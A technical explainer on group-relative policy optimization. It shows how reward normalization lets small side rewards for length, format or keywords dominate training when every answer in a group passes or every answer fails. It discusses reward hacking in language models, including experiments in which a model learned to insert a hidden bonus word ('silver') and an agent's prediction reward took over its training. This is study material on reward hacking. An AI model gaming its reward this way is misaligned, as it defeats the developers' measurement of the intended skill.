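# Task difficulty and side rewards in group-relative reinforcement learning

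## How group-relative training turns rewards into updates

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and updates the model to make better-scoring answers more likely and worse-scoring ones less likely. Developers mostly use it for tasks where a program can check the result, such as solving math problems with known final answers or writing code that must pass tests. Training on such tasks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

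The method learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt, so it is sensitive to prompt difficulty. If a prompt is so hard that every answer fails, or so easy that every answer passes, correctness no longer separates one answer from another. If the trainer also rewards something else, such as brevity or a particular layout, that reward may then be the only remaining training signal.

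### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Training adjusts the numerical weights that produce those probabilities. In supervised training someone supplies a worked answer for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a problem and a way of scoring attempts at it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sets out the loop for newcomers roughly like this:

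1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts.
2. The model writes several complete answers to each prompt. One complete answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts for the same prompt form a group. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. The trainer records the probability that the model gave to each token it chose.
3. A grader, usually a short program, gives each rollout a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
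4. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each rollout did better or worse than the rest of its group.
5. The trainer changes the weights, raising the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it for those with a negative one.
6. The changed model writes the rollouts for the next batch.

A cap limits how far any single batch can move the model. The trainer divides each token's new probability by the one it recorded in step 2, and stops pushing that probability further once the ratio is too far from 1, typically about 20% either way. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless digression in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

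### A group in place of a value model

A reward means little until it is compared with what the model usually earns on the same problem. A pass carries a great deal of information on a problem that the model nearly always fails, but almost none on one that it nearly always solves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind most early training of chat models on human preferences, makes this comparison using a second network, called a value model or critic, which learns to predict the reward that the model being trained is likely to earn. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction.

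*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to avoid the need for a separate value model. A value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds heavily to the memory and computation required. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only with the last one. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the group's average reward. Verma points out that all the rollouts in a group answer the same question, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison, whereas a value model has to estimate that difficulty and can get it wrong.

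Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a learned reward model, whose fine-grained scores would rarely tie exactly. Much of the later work uses pass-or-fail graders and groups of 8 or 16 rollouts, both of which make ties common.

### The arithmetic of one group

The original formula subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

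advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation in this way is std normalization. Take a group of 8 in which one rollout passes. The mean is 0.125. The population standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The pass therefore gets (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, about −0.38. The eight numbers sum to zero, as advantages do in every group, so the lone pass weighs as much as the seven failures together. With seven passes the signs reverse: each pass gets +0.38 and the lone failure −2.65. An even split gives +1 and −1. (Code that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by G − 1 where the population version divides by G, produces slightly smaller figures: +2.47 and −0.35 for one pass in 8.)

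*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reduces the advantage formula, for k passes in a group of G, to √((G − k)/k) for a pass and −√(k/(G − k)) for a failure. The advantage is largest in magnitude for a lone pass or a lone failure, at √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of 8, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64.

No advantage can exceed √(G − 1), whatever kind of reward the trainer uses. If one reward is a distance d above the mean, the other rewards' deviations from the mean must sum to −d, so the standard deviation is at least d/√(G − 1). The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages. Giving 10 for a pass instead of 1 multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

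When a group has 0 or 8 passes, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so training code adds a small constant to the denominator or sets a small floor on it to avoid dividing by zero. Such a group is called uniform, either all-fail or all-pass, while a group with at least one pass and one failure is called mixed.

### How often groups come out uniform

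The pass rate p is the probability that the current model's rollout on a prompt succeeds. If the rollouts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *Where Groups Split* (2026) states the sum as a lemma:

chance of a uniform group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves nine times in ten is as likely to produce a uniform group as one that it solves once in ten. For G = 8:

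| Pass rate, hard prompt | Pass rate, easy prompt | Chance of a uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 85% |

Larger groups reduce the chance that every rollout fails, but they take more compute. At a pass rate of 0.1, doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts cuts that chance from 43% to 19%. At a pass rate of 0.02, it is still 72% with 16 rollouts and 27% with 64.

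The share of uniform groups in a dataset depends on how its pass rates are spread. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with 64 previously logged Llama-3.1-8B rollouts each. They expect 44% of groups to be uniform at G = 8, 32% at G = 16, and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of 8 directly from the logged rollouts gave 43%, so assuming independence introduces little error here. They also call 11.2% of the problems irreducible because the model passed either none or all of its 64 attempts, but that is too strong. A prompt with a true pass rate of 1% shows no pass in 64 attempts about half the time, so some of those problems would eventually yield a mixed group.

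Live training runs show similar or higher shares. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and the uniform share rose from about 40% to 69% over the run. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. They link this pattern to the rising uniform share and call the effect signal exhaustion. The timing fits that explanation, though a plateau can have other causes. *EP-GRPO* (2026), using the MATH dataset with G = 8, reports that group rewards had zero spread at 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. That share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

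The mix of all-fail and all-pass groups changes as a model improves. On a task with very sparse rewards, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports about 90% all-fail groups at the start of training and fewer later. In Tan and colleagues' run, the growth came from prompts the model had mastered. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, counted only all-fail groups and still found more than 35% of prompts affected in runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also compared two GRPO variants across checkpoints and found that a higher all-fail share went with a lower relative test score (a correlation of −0.86). This is weak evidence that all-fail groups cause poor results, since a weaker model fails more prompts anyway.

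### What a uniform group leaves behind

When correctness is the only reward, a group whose answers all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Verma describes a first run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task, and notes that such a flat reward is easy to mistake for stable training.

Many runs also penalize the model for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Shao and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 0.04. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set it to zero. They reason that the penalty exists to keep a model in the region where a learned reward model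 is accurate, and that a rule-based grader doesn't need this protection. A uniform group can affect the model only through this penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this case directly by running GRPO on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always solved or never solved in 512 rollouts. The paper's training setup has a group size of 8 and a small KL coefficient of 0.001. The advantage signal vanished and the KL term dominated the update, so training on these problems kept the model close to where it started and did not improve it. These prompts are far more extreme than those behind the typical uniform group in a training batch. A prompt with a 1% pass rate has less than a 1% chance of failing all 512 rollouts, but more than a 90% chance of failing all 8 in a group.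 Most uniform groups come from prompts that could still provide a useful training signal if sampled again.

A model can change even when every advantage is zero, and the KL penalty may be part of the cause. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four olympiad problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could not solve. The reward and the reward-driven loss stayed at zero throughout, but the model's outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest this happened because shorter outputs incur a smaller KL penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that starts out identical to its reference has no penalty to reduce. Something else, perhaps numerical error, has to move it first. In a companion run on eight easy problems, progress stalled once the model solved all of them.

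Uniform groups can still affect training when the trainer makes several passes over the same batch. They do nothing on the first pass, but the mixed groups change the weights, which all prompts share, and so change how the model would answer the prompts in the uniform groups. If the objective penalizes moving away from the version of the model that generated the batch, the uniform groups pull the model back toward that version on later passes. *Target Policy Optimization* treats this pull as potentially useful, and as a reason not to dismiss uniform groups as useless. Other trainers discard them and sample replacements, a practice known as dynamic sampling.

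### Leaving out the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With this mean-only normalization, if one attempt in a group of 8 passes, it gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. They object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where it is small, which are the very hard and the very easy ones.

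Bay and Yearick show that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the total update from a group with both passes and failures is the average direction of its passes minus that of its failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards under std normalization and by the square of that standard deviation under mean-only normalization. Other things equal, a group with one pass in 8 produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's under std normalization, and 44% as large under mean-only normalization. An evenly split group produces the largest update under both rules, so std normalization gives hard prompts extra weight only relative to mean-only normalization.

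Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, with starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with std-normalized advantages and 0.88 with mean-only advantages. The simulation used one adjustable number per prompt instead of a language model. Mean-only advantages are always smaller, so part of the gap may be due to slower learning.

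Dr. GRPO also removes the original GRPO's division of each rollout's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues argue that this division softens the penalty on long wrong answers and so encourages them. Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation, since a longer rollout adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, but they too conclude that a negative advantage favors longer output. In a uniform group, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage is zero and dividing by length has no effect.

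### When the reward and the goal come apart

This arithmetic uses the reward the grader reports, which may not match what the developers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Formally, a proxy is hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then gets a higher reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though this leaves the house dirtier.

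They prove that, over the full range of possible behavior, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behavior exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This means that a harmful change is possible, but not that a given training run will find it, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative. People who run such training use the term a little more loosely, for any run in which the measured reward rises while the intended performance stagnates or falls.

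In GRPO, what a run learns depends on what varies within its groups. So far, only the main reward could vary, which is the reward for the skill being trained, here correctness. Many runs add a side reward for length, format or good tool use, and some give one by accident through a quirk of the grader. In a uniform group, where every response gets the same main reward, that reward drops out of the calculation. What does the update reinforce when a side reward still varies?

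## What the update rewards when the main reward is constant

When every rollout in a group earns the same main reward, the update reinforces whatever earns a higher side reward. Under std normalization, the strength of this reinforcement doesn't depend on the side reward's scale, so a bonus one hundredth the size of the reward for a correct answer can affect the update as much as correctness does in other groups.

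In an appendix to *EFRame*, a paper on training models that reason about images, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave an early description of the problem. Once accuracy stops varying within a group, they write, side rewards such as length or format dominate the advantages. A wrong answer can then be rewarded for being short, and a correct one penalized for being long. They explain this with words and a diagram but no derivation, and they responded by using pass-or-fail rewards wherever possible. A few lines of algebra show how completely the side rewards determine the advantages in this case.

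### Why the weight cancels

Write each rollout's reward as a main part plus a weighted side part:

reward = main + w × side

Now suppose the main part is the same for all the rollouts. The group mean contains that same constant, so subtracting the mean removes it:

reward − group mean = w × (side − mean side)

It makes no difference at this point whether the rollouts all failed or all passed. The constant adds nothing to the spread of the rewards either, so their standard deviation is w times the standard deviation of the side rewards. Dividing one by the other gives

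advantage = (side − mean side) ÷ standard deviation of side

The side reward's weight also cancels, so these are exactly the advantages the group would get if the side reward were the only reward. Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same result in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* for groups whose answers all agree with the majority vote, which they use in place of an answer key.

Suppose four wrong answers have 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and each gets a brevity bonus of 0.01 × (1 − length/1000). The bonuses are 0.008, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.002. Their mean is 0.005 and their standard deviation is about 0.00224, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of 0.003 ÷ 0.00224, or about +1.34. The table adds three variations.

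| Length | All wrong, weight 0.01 | All wrong, weight 0.001 | 800-token answer correct, weight 0.01 | All wrong, weight 0.01, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −0.573 | +0.003 |
| 400 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.577 | +0.001 |
| 600 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.582 | −0.001 |
| 800 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.732 | −0.003 |

When every answer is wrong, cutting the bonus weight tenfold doesn't change the advantages. If the 800-token answer is instead correct and earns 1 plus its bonus, the standard deviation rises to 0.43, and the advantage gap between the 200-token and 600-token answers falls from 1.79 to about 0.009. The bonus then acts as the mild tie-breaker its designer presumably intended, and a smaller weight would make it milder still. Tuning the weight on prompts of medium difficulty will therefore make the side reward look harmless, without showing its effect on prompts the model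 always fails.

### What the cancellation requires

The side reward has to differ between rollouts in the same group, because a bonus they all share disappears when the group mean is subtracted. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a related case in which a bonus multiplies the reward of every correct answer in a group by the same factor. The factor scales the deviations and the standard deviation equally, so the bonus adds little or no relative advantage, even though the trainer intended it to count.

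For a side reward to have an effect, the model must also produce the rewarded behavior some of the time. Length varies in almost every group, so a length reward is nearly always active. A bonus for a particular keyword has no effect until a rollout contains it. If the model writes the keyword in 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of 8 will include it. In an all-fail group where exactly one of the 8 rollouts has the keyword, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer to a hard problem. Rare behavior therefore gets the largest advantage per rollout, and the resulting update makes it more common.

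Finally, the spread of the weighted side reward has to be large compared with the small constant that training code adds to the denominator. Adding the constant multiplies every advantage by spread ÷ (spread + constant). With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the brevity bonus at a weight of 0.001 loses less than half a percent of its effect, and the advantages halve only when the weight falls to about 0.0000045. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, they halve at a weight of about 0.00045. A small enough weight therefore does shrink the advantages, but it would also leave the side reward with almost no influence in mixed groups, where the trainer presumably wanted it to have some.

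*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on training models to operate phone apps, describes how advantages shrink toward zero below this floor, where the constant dominates. Its plots mark a spread of 0.01 as the threshold for low variation. But the brevity bonus above has a spread of only 0.0022 and still yields full-size advantages when the constant is 10⁻⁶, so a group below that threshold can still influence the model.

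### What mean-only normalization changes

Mean-only normalization subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages still scale with the side reward's weight. The four wrong answers get +0.003, +0.001, −0.001 and −0.003, or a tenth of those values if the weight is 0.001. Under the same rule, a correct 800-token answer in the mixed group would get +0.747, about 250 times the largest of those four values. All-fail groups therefore contribute very little to the update compared with mixed groups.

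However, the update still favors the shortest failure, which moves the model away from a solution on problems that need long working. How much this matters depends partly on the rest of the batch. Most trainers use Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If mixed groups become rare and little else contributes to the gradient, Adam will scale this small but steady contribution back up.

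Restoring the weight also has a drawback when the trainer wants the side reward. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes normalizing each reward separately, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a required format. The model produced the correct format 76% of the time with std normalization, averaged over five runs, and 0% of the time with mean-only normalization. Part of the reason may be that the format reward was too weak to compete, but that hardly explains the whole result, since the untrained model already produced the correct format about 5% of the time.

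### Correct answers that the update pushes down

If all four answers in the example are correct, every reward rises by 1 and the advantages stay the same. The 800-token answer gets −1.34 despite being correct, which is more negative than the −1 each wrong answer gets in an evenly split group. Advantages sum to zero, so whenever a side reward varies within an all-pass group, at least one correct answer must get a negative advantage.

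Sometimes the trainer wants a side reward to determine the update when the main reward is constant. Gwak and Ritter aim to teach a model preferences among answers that receive the same correctness reward. They score each answer that agrees with the majority by the model's own confidence, or by how its uncertainty rises and falls along the text, and cap the resulting adjustment at 0.05 so that it can never outweigh agreement. The cap preserves the order of the rewards, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't limit the advantages in a unanimous group. Random scores, which they use in a comparison run, also produce full-size advantages in unanimous groups, so that run isn't equivalent to training without a side reward.

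The update can also make a correct answer less likely in a mixed group. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GDEPO* for models that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A rollout's advantage is negative whenever its total reward is below the group mean. If the correct proofs' average total reward is below that mean, at least one correct proof is too, and the update makes that proof less likely. This can happen when the wrong proofs score much better than the correct ones on the side rewards.

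Yan and colleagues present the condition as both necessary and sufficient, but their proof of necessity fails because one correct answer can score below the group mean even when the average correct answer scores above it. Suppose the brevity bonus has a weight of 1, and a group contains correct answers of 100, 100 and 900 tokens and a wrong answer of 500. The total rewards are 1.9, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.35. The correct answers average 1.63, yet the 900-token one gets a negative advantage (about −0.42 after dividing by the group's standard deviation). The problem is therefore more common than their condition suggests.

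For a main reward of 0 or 1, the exact condition is simple. A correct answer gets a negative advantage when

w × (mean side − its own side) > share of failures in the group

If the side reward runs from 0 to 1, a mixed group can meet this condition only if the weight exceeds 1/(G − 1), which is 0.14 for a group of 8 and 0.07 for a group of 16. *GDEPO* far exceeds that threshold. It gives +1 or −1 for correctness and adds two side rewards, for length and for avoiding repetition, which each run from −1 to +1 and have the same weight as correctness. In an all-pass group, the share of failures is zero, so any positive weight is enough.

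### How large the advantages can get

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why models trained with length penalties can collapse into very short, wrong answers. It considers a group of two wrong answers whose only reward is a length penalty, and argues that the advantage grows without bound as the two lengths converge. The paper's formula contradicts this, since it gives an advantage with a magnitude of exactly 1 whenever the lengths differ. The error comes from letting the standard deviation shrink while holding the difference in length fixed. With two answers, the standard deviation is always half the difference, so their ratio stays constant.

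The limit of √(G − 1) still holds, so no advantage in their groups of 16 can exceed 3.87. But the advantage per unit of reward difference grows as the rewards get closer together, until the stabilizing constant limits it. Under the 0.01 brevity bonus, two wrong answers of 100 and 900 tokens differ in reward by 0.008 and get advantages of +1 and −1. Answers of 500 and 510 tokens differ by 0.0001 and get almost the same +1 and −1, which is about 80 times as much advantage per unit of reward difference.

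Because of the bound, advantages in an all-fail group are no larger than those in ordinary mixed groups, so an alarm set to catch extreme advantages during training may never go off. The damage can come from many updates of normal size that all favor the same behavior, rather than from the explosive gradient spikes that Lee and colleagues describe. This is consistent with their experimental result that a length penalty on wrong answers led to collapse even at a weight of 0.01, which the cancellation explains without any divergence.

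### When several small rewards compete

Real training runs often have more than one small reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) analyzes this case for a model acting as an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, and the agent receives 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicts features of its next observation, and a program scores the prediction from 0 to 1. The side reward is 0.1 times the change in that score from one step to the next. These changes largely cancel over an episode, so the side rewards total at most 0.1 in either direction, which looks negligible beside 10. The agent also loses 0.1 for an invalid action.

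In an all-fail group, an episode's reward is a constant plus w × s − p, where s is the accumulated change in the prediction score and p the accumulated penalty. Wang's Proposition 1 describes the two extremes:

- If the spread of w × s is much larger than both the spread of p and the stabilizing constant, the advantage approaches (s − mean s) ÷ standard deviation of s.
- If the spread of p is much larger than both the spread of w × s and the constant, it approaches −(p − mean p) ÷ standard deviation of p.

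Neither expression contains the weight, which affects the result only when the two spreads are of similar size. Reducing the weight therefore has no effect at first. Once it is low enough, the update amplifies the penalty instead and trains the agent at full strength to avoid invalid actions.

Proposition 2 covers saturation, the point at which all the rollouts earn nearly the same side reward. As the spread of w × s vanishes relative to the other terms, its contribution to the advantage goes to zero. If the penalty still varies, it then dominates the advantage. Otherwise, the constant in the denominator dominates the standard deviation, and the advantages vanish. On this account, the danger of a side reward depends on how long it keeps varying within groups and little on its average size.

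Saturation gives limited protection in practice, because a side reward can cause harm before it saturates, and some never saturate. Wang expected a reward for improvements in prediction accuracy to fade as the agent mastered prediction. Accuracy leveled off at 0.92, but the step-to-step scores kept fluctuating and the agent kept receiving the reward.

The training code in these experiments also allowed larger advantages than normalizing over four episode totals would. It treated every step as a separate sample and computed one mean and one standard deviation over all the steps in the group, up to 4 × 50 = 200 values. With the sample standard deviation, the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for 4 values and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2 at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, all beyond the ±1.5 limit for four episode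 totals.

Pooling the steps also removes the apparent protection of the limit on the episode total. If the prediction score goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the changes are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the side reward for the episode totals zero. But the code normalizes the individual steps, which still differ.

The three measurements are consistent with the claim that the weight cancels, since they show no trend across a tenfold range of weights. They don't show which small reward dominated, because Proposition 1 predicts a flat line in either case. Wang logged only batch averages of the two terms, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the spread came from each. The evidence against the prediction reward is that runs with the same penalty and normalization trained normally without it and collapsed when Wang added it.

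### Scores that nearly tie

A side reward can dominate the update even when the main reward isn't constant, as long as the main reward varies less than the weighted side reward. Suppose a grader gives partial credit, and four programs of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A brevity bonus with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. The totals are 0.58, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55, so the advantages run from +1.34 for the worst program to −1.34 for the best. If the scores had been 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same bonus would not have changed the programs' order.

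Wang offers this explanation for a failure in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent's main reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how well its purchase matches a request. In an easy version of the task, episodes were short and the prediction reward suppressed learning from the start, even though the continuous scores prevented strict all-fail groups. The explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, but Wang did not record how much of the spread each reward supplied, so the only evidence for it is the failure it is meant to explain.

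Even without a side reward, std normalization can amplify grading error when scores are close. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 with one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Std normalization gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the responses in the second group may not really differ in quality. In a diagnostic run, the version that only subtracted the mean and multiplied by a fixed factor improved faster and reached a higher peak.

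*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the pattern by treating each reward as true quality plus noise. When scores are close together, most of the spread can be noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies it. Dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when a learned reward model did the scoring, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Unlike random grading errors, which favor no particular behavior and tend to average out over many groups, a length bonus pushes in the same direction every time.

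## Experiments in which a side reward took over

The cancellation describes a single update. Experiments are needed to show whether thousands of such updates change what a model does, and three controlled studies appeared between May and July 2026. One gave a side reward for using a particular word, another for predicting the next observation, and the third for writing less. All three include runs in which the side reward took over, but only Wang's study removes the suspected causes one at a time.

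### A secret bonus for the word "silver"

Prime Intellect, which runs a platform for reinforcement learning, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on writing tasks that a program can check (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). One task is to write exactly five sentences on the benefits of exercise. Each sentence must have 8 to 15 words and start with a different letter, the text must be in lowercase without commas, and "energy" must appear at least twice. With three more rules about vocabulary, there are nine checks, which determine the main reward.

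Another check looked for "silver", a word that has nothing to do with the tasks and that the prompts never mentioned. The total reward was

total = (1 − h) × main reward + h × side reward

where the side reward is 1 if the text contains "silver" and 0 if it doesn't. A keyword suits this kind of test because nobody has to judge whether the model exploited the grader.

Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. Five runs used the same prompts and secret bonus but different rules for turning the checks into a main reward.

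| Rule for the main reward | Main reward during training | Step at which half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model could not earn the main reward and slowest when it could still increase that reward. Prime Intellect concludes that tasks of moderate difficulty are the most robust to reward hacking, because progress on the task competes with the hidden bonus in shaping the update.

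However, "silver" came to appear in half the texts in all five runs, so difficulty affected when the model learned the hack but not whether it did. Someone who stopped training at step 50 would have judged three of the five configurations safe.

The ranking is also less secure than it looks. The two runs with room to improve are 19 steps apart, but the run that averages all checks and the run that requires only one check to pass are just 7 steps apart. The main reward also rose more in the run where "silver" spread sooner (by 0.28, against 0.18), the opposite of what competition would suggest. The runs differed in more than difficulty, too. Requiring every check to pass makes a graded score all-or-nothing, which changes how often main rewards tie within a group even though the prompt stays the same.

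Prime Intellect gives one number per configuration, with no seed count or measure of spread. A separate experiment on system prompts gives a rough idea of the noise. With no system prompt, "silver" took off at step 64. That run probably used the average of all checks, which would make it a repeat of the 58-step run. If so, differences of about 6 steps could be chance, although the gap between 38 and 77 probably isn't. The company says showing the effect took $0.64 and 30 minutes, so at that price ten seeds for each of the five configurations would have cost about $32.

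Less expectedly, telling the models in the same experiment not to write about metals or metallic colors brought the takeoff forward, from step 64 to step 41 in the 1B model and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3B model. Prime Intellect suggests that the instruction primes related words and that small models handle the "do not" poorly. A prompt that allowed the models to optimize for any scoring pattern brought the takeoff forward to step 51 in the 1B model, but the 3B model had no takeoff within 100 steps. Each condition apparently had only one run, so this difference between the models could be an effect of size or just noise.

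### Competition without amplification

In the 38-step run, the main reward was constant, so the side reward set the advantages. It would have done so at full strength, as in the cancellation, only with std normalization, which Prime Intellect's trainer probably didn't use. The study doesn't state its advantage formula, but Prime Intellect's documentation gives mean-only normalization as the trainer's default. The company says its hosted training service runs on the same software, and the service's full list of settings, in *Advanced Configurations*, has no option for normalization. The service's default learning rate matches the one in the study.

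With mean-only normalization, the advantage is a plain sum:

advantage = (1 − h) × (main − mean main) + h × (side − mean side)

The second term is the same size whether or not the main reward varies, so nothing within the group amplifies the bonus. Only the first term changes. If the main reward varies, a text that contains "silver" but fails several checks can still get a negative advantage. If the main reward is constant, every text with the word gets a positive advantage whenever some other text in the group lacks it. Lack of competition from the main reward is therefore the better explanation, and it fits a result in which difficulty shifted the timing by a few dozen steps.

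Some amplification could still happen across the whole batch. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales up gradients that stay small. The hosted service's documented defaults also drop rollouts with zero advantage before each update, and the trainer averages the loss over the remaining tokens. When the main reward is unreachable, nearly all of the update would then come from groups in which "silver" varies. It is unclear whether the version used for the study did the same.

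The weight h also matters under mean-only normalization because it doesn't cancel, but Prime Intellect doesn't report its value. A smaller bonus might have taken much longer to spread, so the step counts can't be used to predict how soon a hack would appear in another run.

### Rare words and a forbidden letter

Prime Intellect tested how rare a behavior can be and still take over. It asked the model for a story about an ancient forest, with no other constraints, and rewarded a different word in each run.

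| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Step at which half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe and that rare hacks just take longer to spread. The runs show that a word the model almost never used can spread to nearly half its stories in 100 steps. But the starting rates of the rarest words are very uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

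The study also reports that the effect of rarity flattens below 1%, but its figures suggest the reverse. Each doubling of the starting rate saves about 3 steps between "midnight" and "forgotten", but about 15 between "ocean" and "midnight". The effect looks flat only between "copper" and "ocean", which nearly tie.

The size of the run also limits how rare a behavior can be and still be reinforced. A run of 100 steps samples 12,800 stories, so a word that the model uses once in 100,000 stories has only about a 12% chance of appearing, and the update can't reinforce it until it does. Longer runs with larger batches will sample rarer behavior.

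Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the story. Nine other words the researchers tracked shifted by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect thinks the model moved from fairy-tale stories toward adventure stories, in which a weekday fits more easily. This is expected when every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, because the update reinforces the whole story along with the rewarded word. Rewarding "copper", which suits a forest story, caused almost no such shift.

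Prime Intellect then returned to the constrained tasks and added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v". Using "silver" now broke an explicit rule, yet the hack became easier. The study's explanation is that so many common words contain a "v" that the rule capped the main reward, so the bonus became the main way to raise the score.

The scoring may offer a simpler explanation. A text that already contains "very" or "have" has failed the new check, so adding "silver" doesn't lower its score. Even a text with no other "v" may lose little. If the main reward averages ten equally weighted checks, failing one lowers the total reward by (1 − h)/10 and using the word adds h, so the hack raises the total whenever h is above about 0.09. One check among ten may therefore be too small a penalty to prevent the hack.

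### Agents that learned to stay predictable

Wang studied a richer side reward, given for predicting the next observation in ALFWorld's simulated household chores. The agent predicts its location, whether any objects are in view and the state of containers, and its reward goes up or down slightly with the accuracy of these predictions. Researchers have proposed such rewards because an agent that can foresee the results of its actions should plan better, and because success alone gives little feedback early in training.

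Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the 150 steps used 32 episodes in groups of four, about a quarter of the usual training budget for the task. Before the runs finished, Wang published cryptographic fingerprints of the predictions so that nobody could adjust them afterwards.

With std normalization, training fell into a loop:

1. The agent fails most tasks, so many groups are all-fail.
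2. In those groups, prediction scores supply much of the remaining difference between steps, and normalization scales it up to full-size advantages.
3. The update favors steps on which the prediction score rises and disfavors those on which it falls. Scores tend to fall when the agent goes somewhere unfamiliar.
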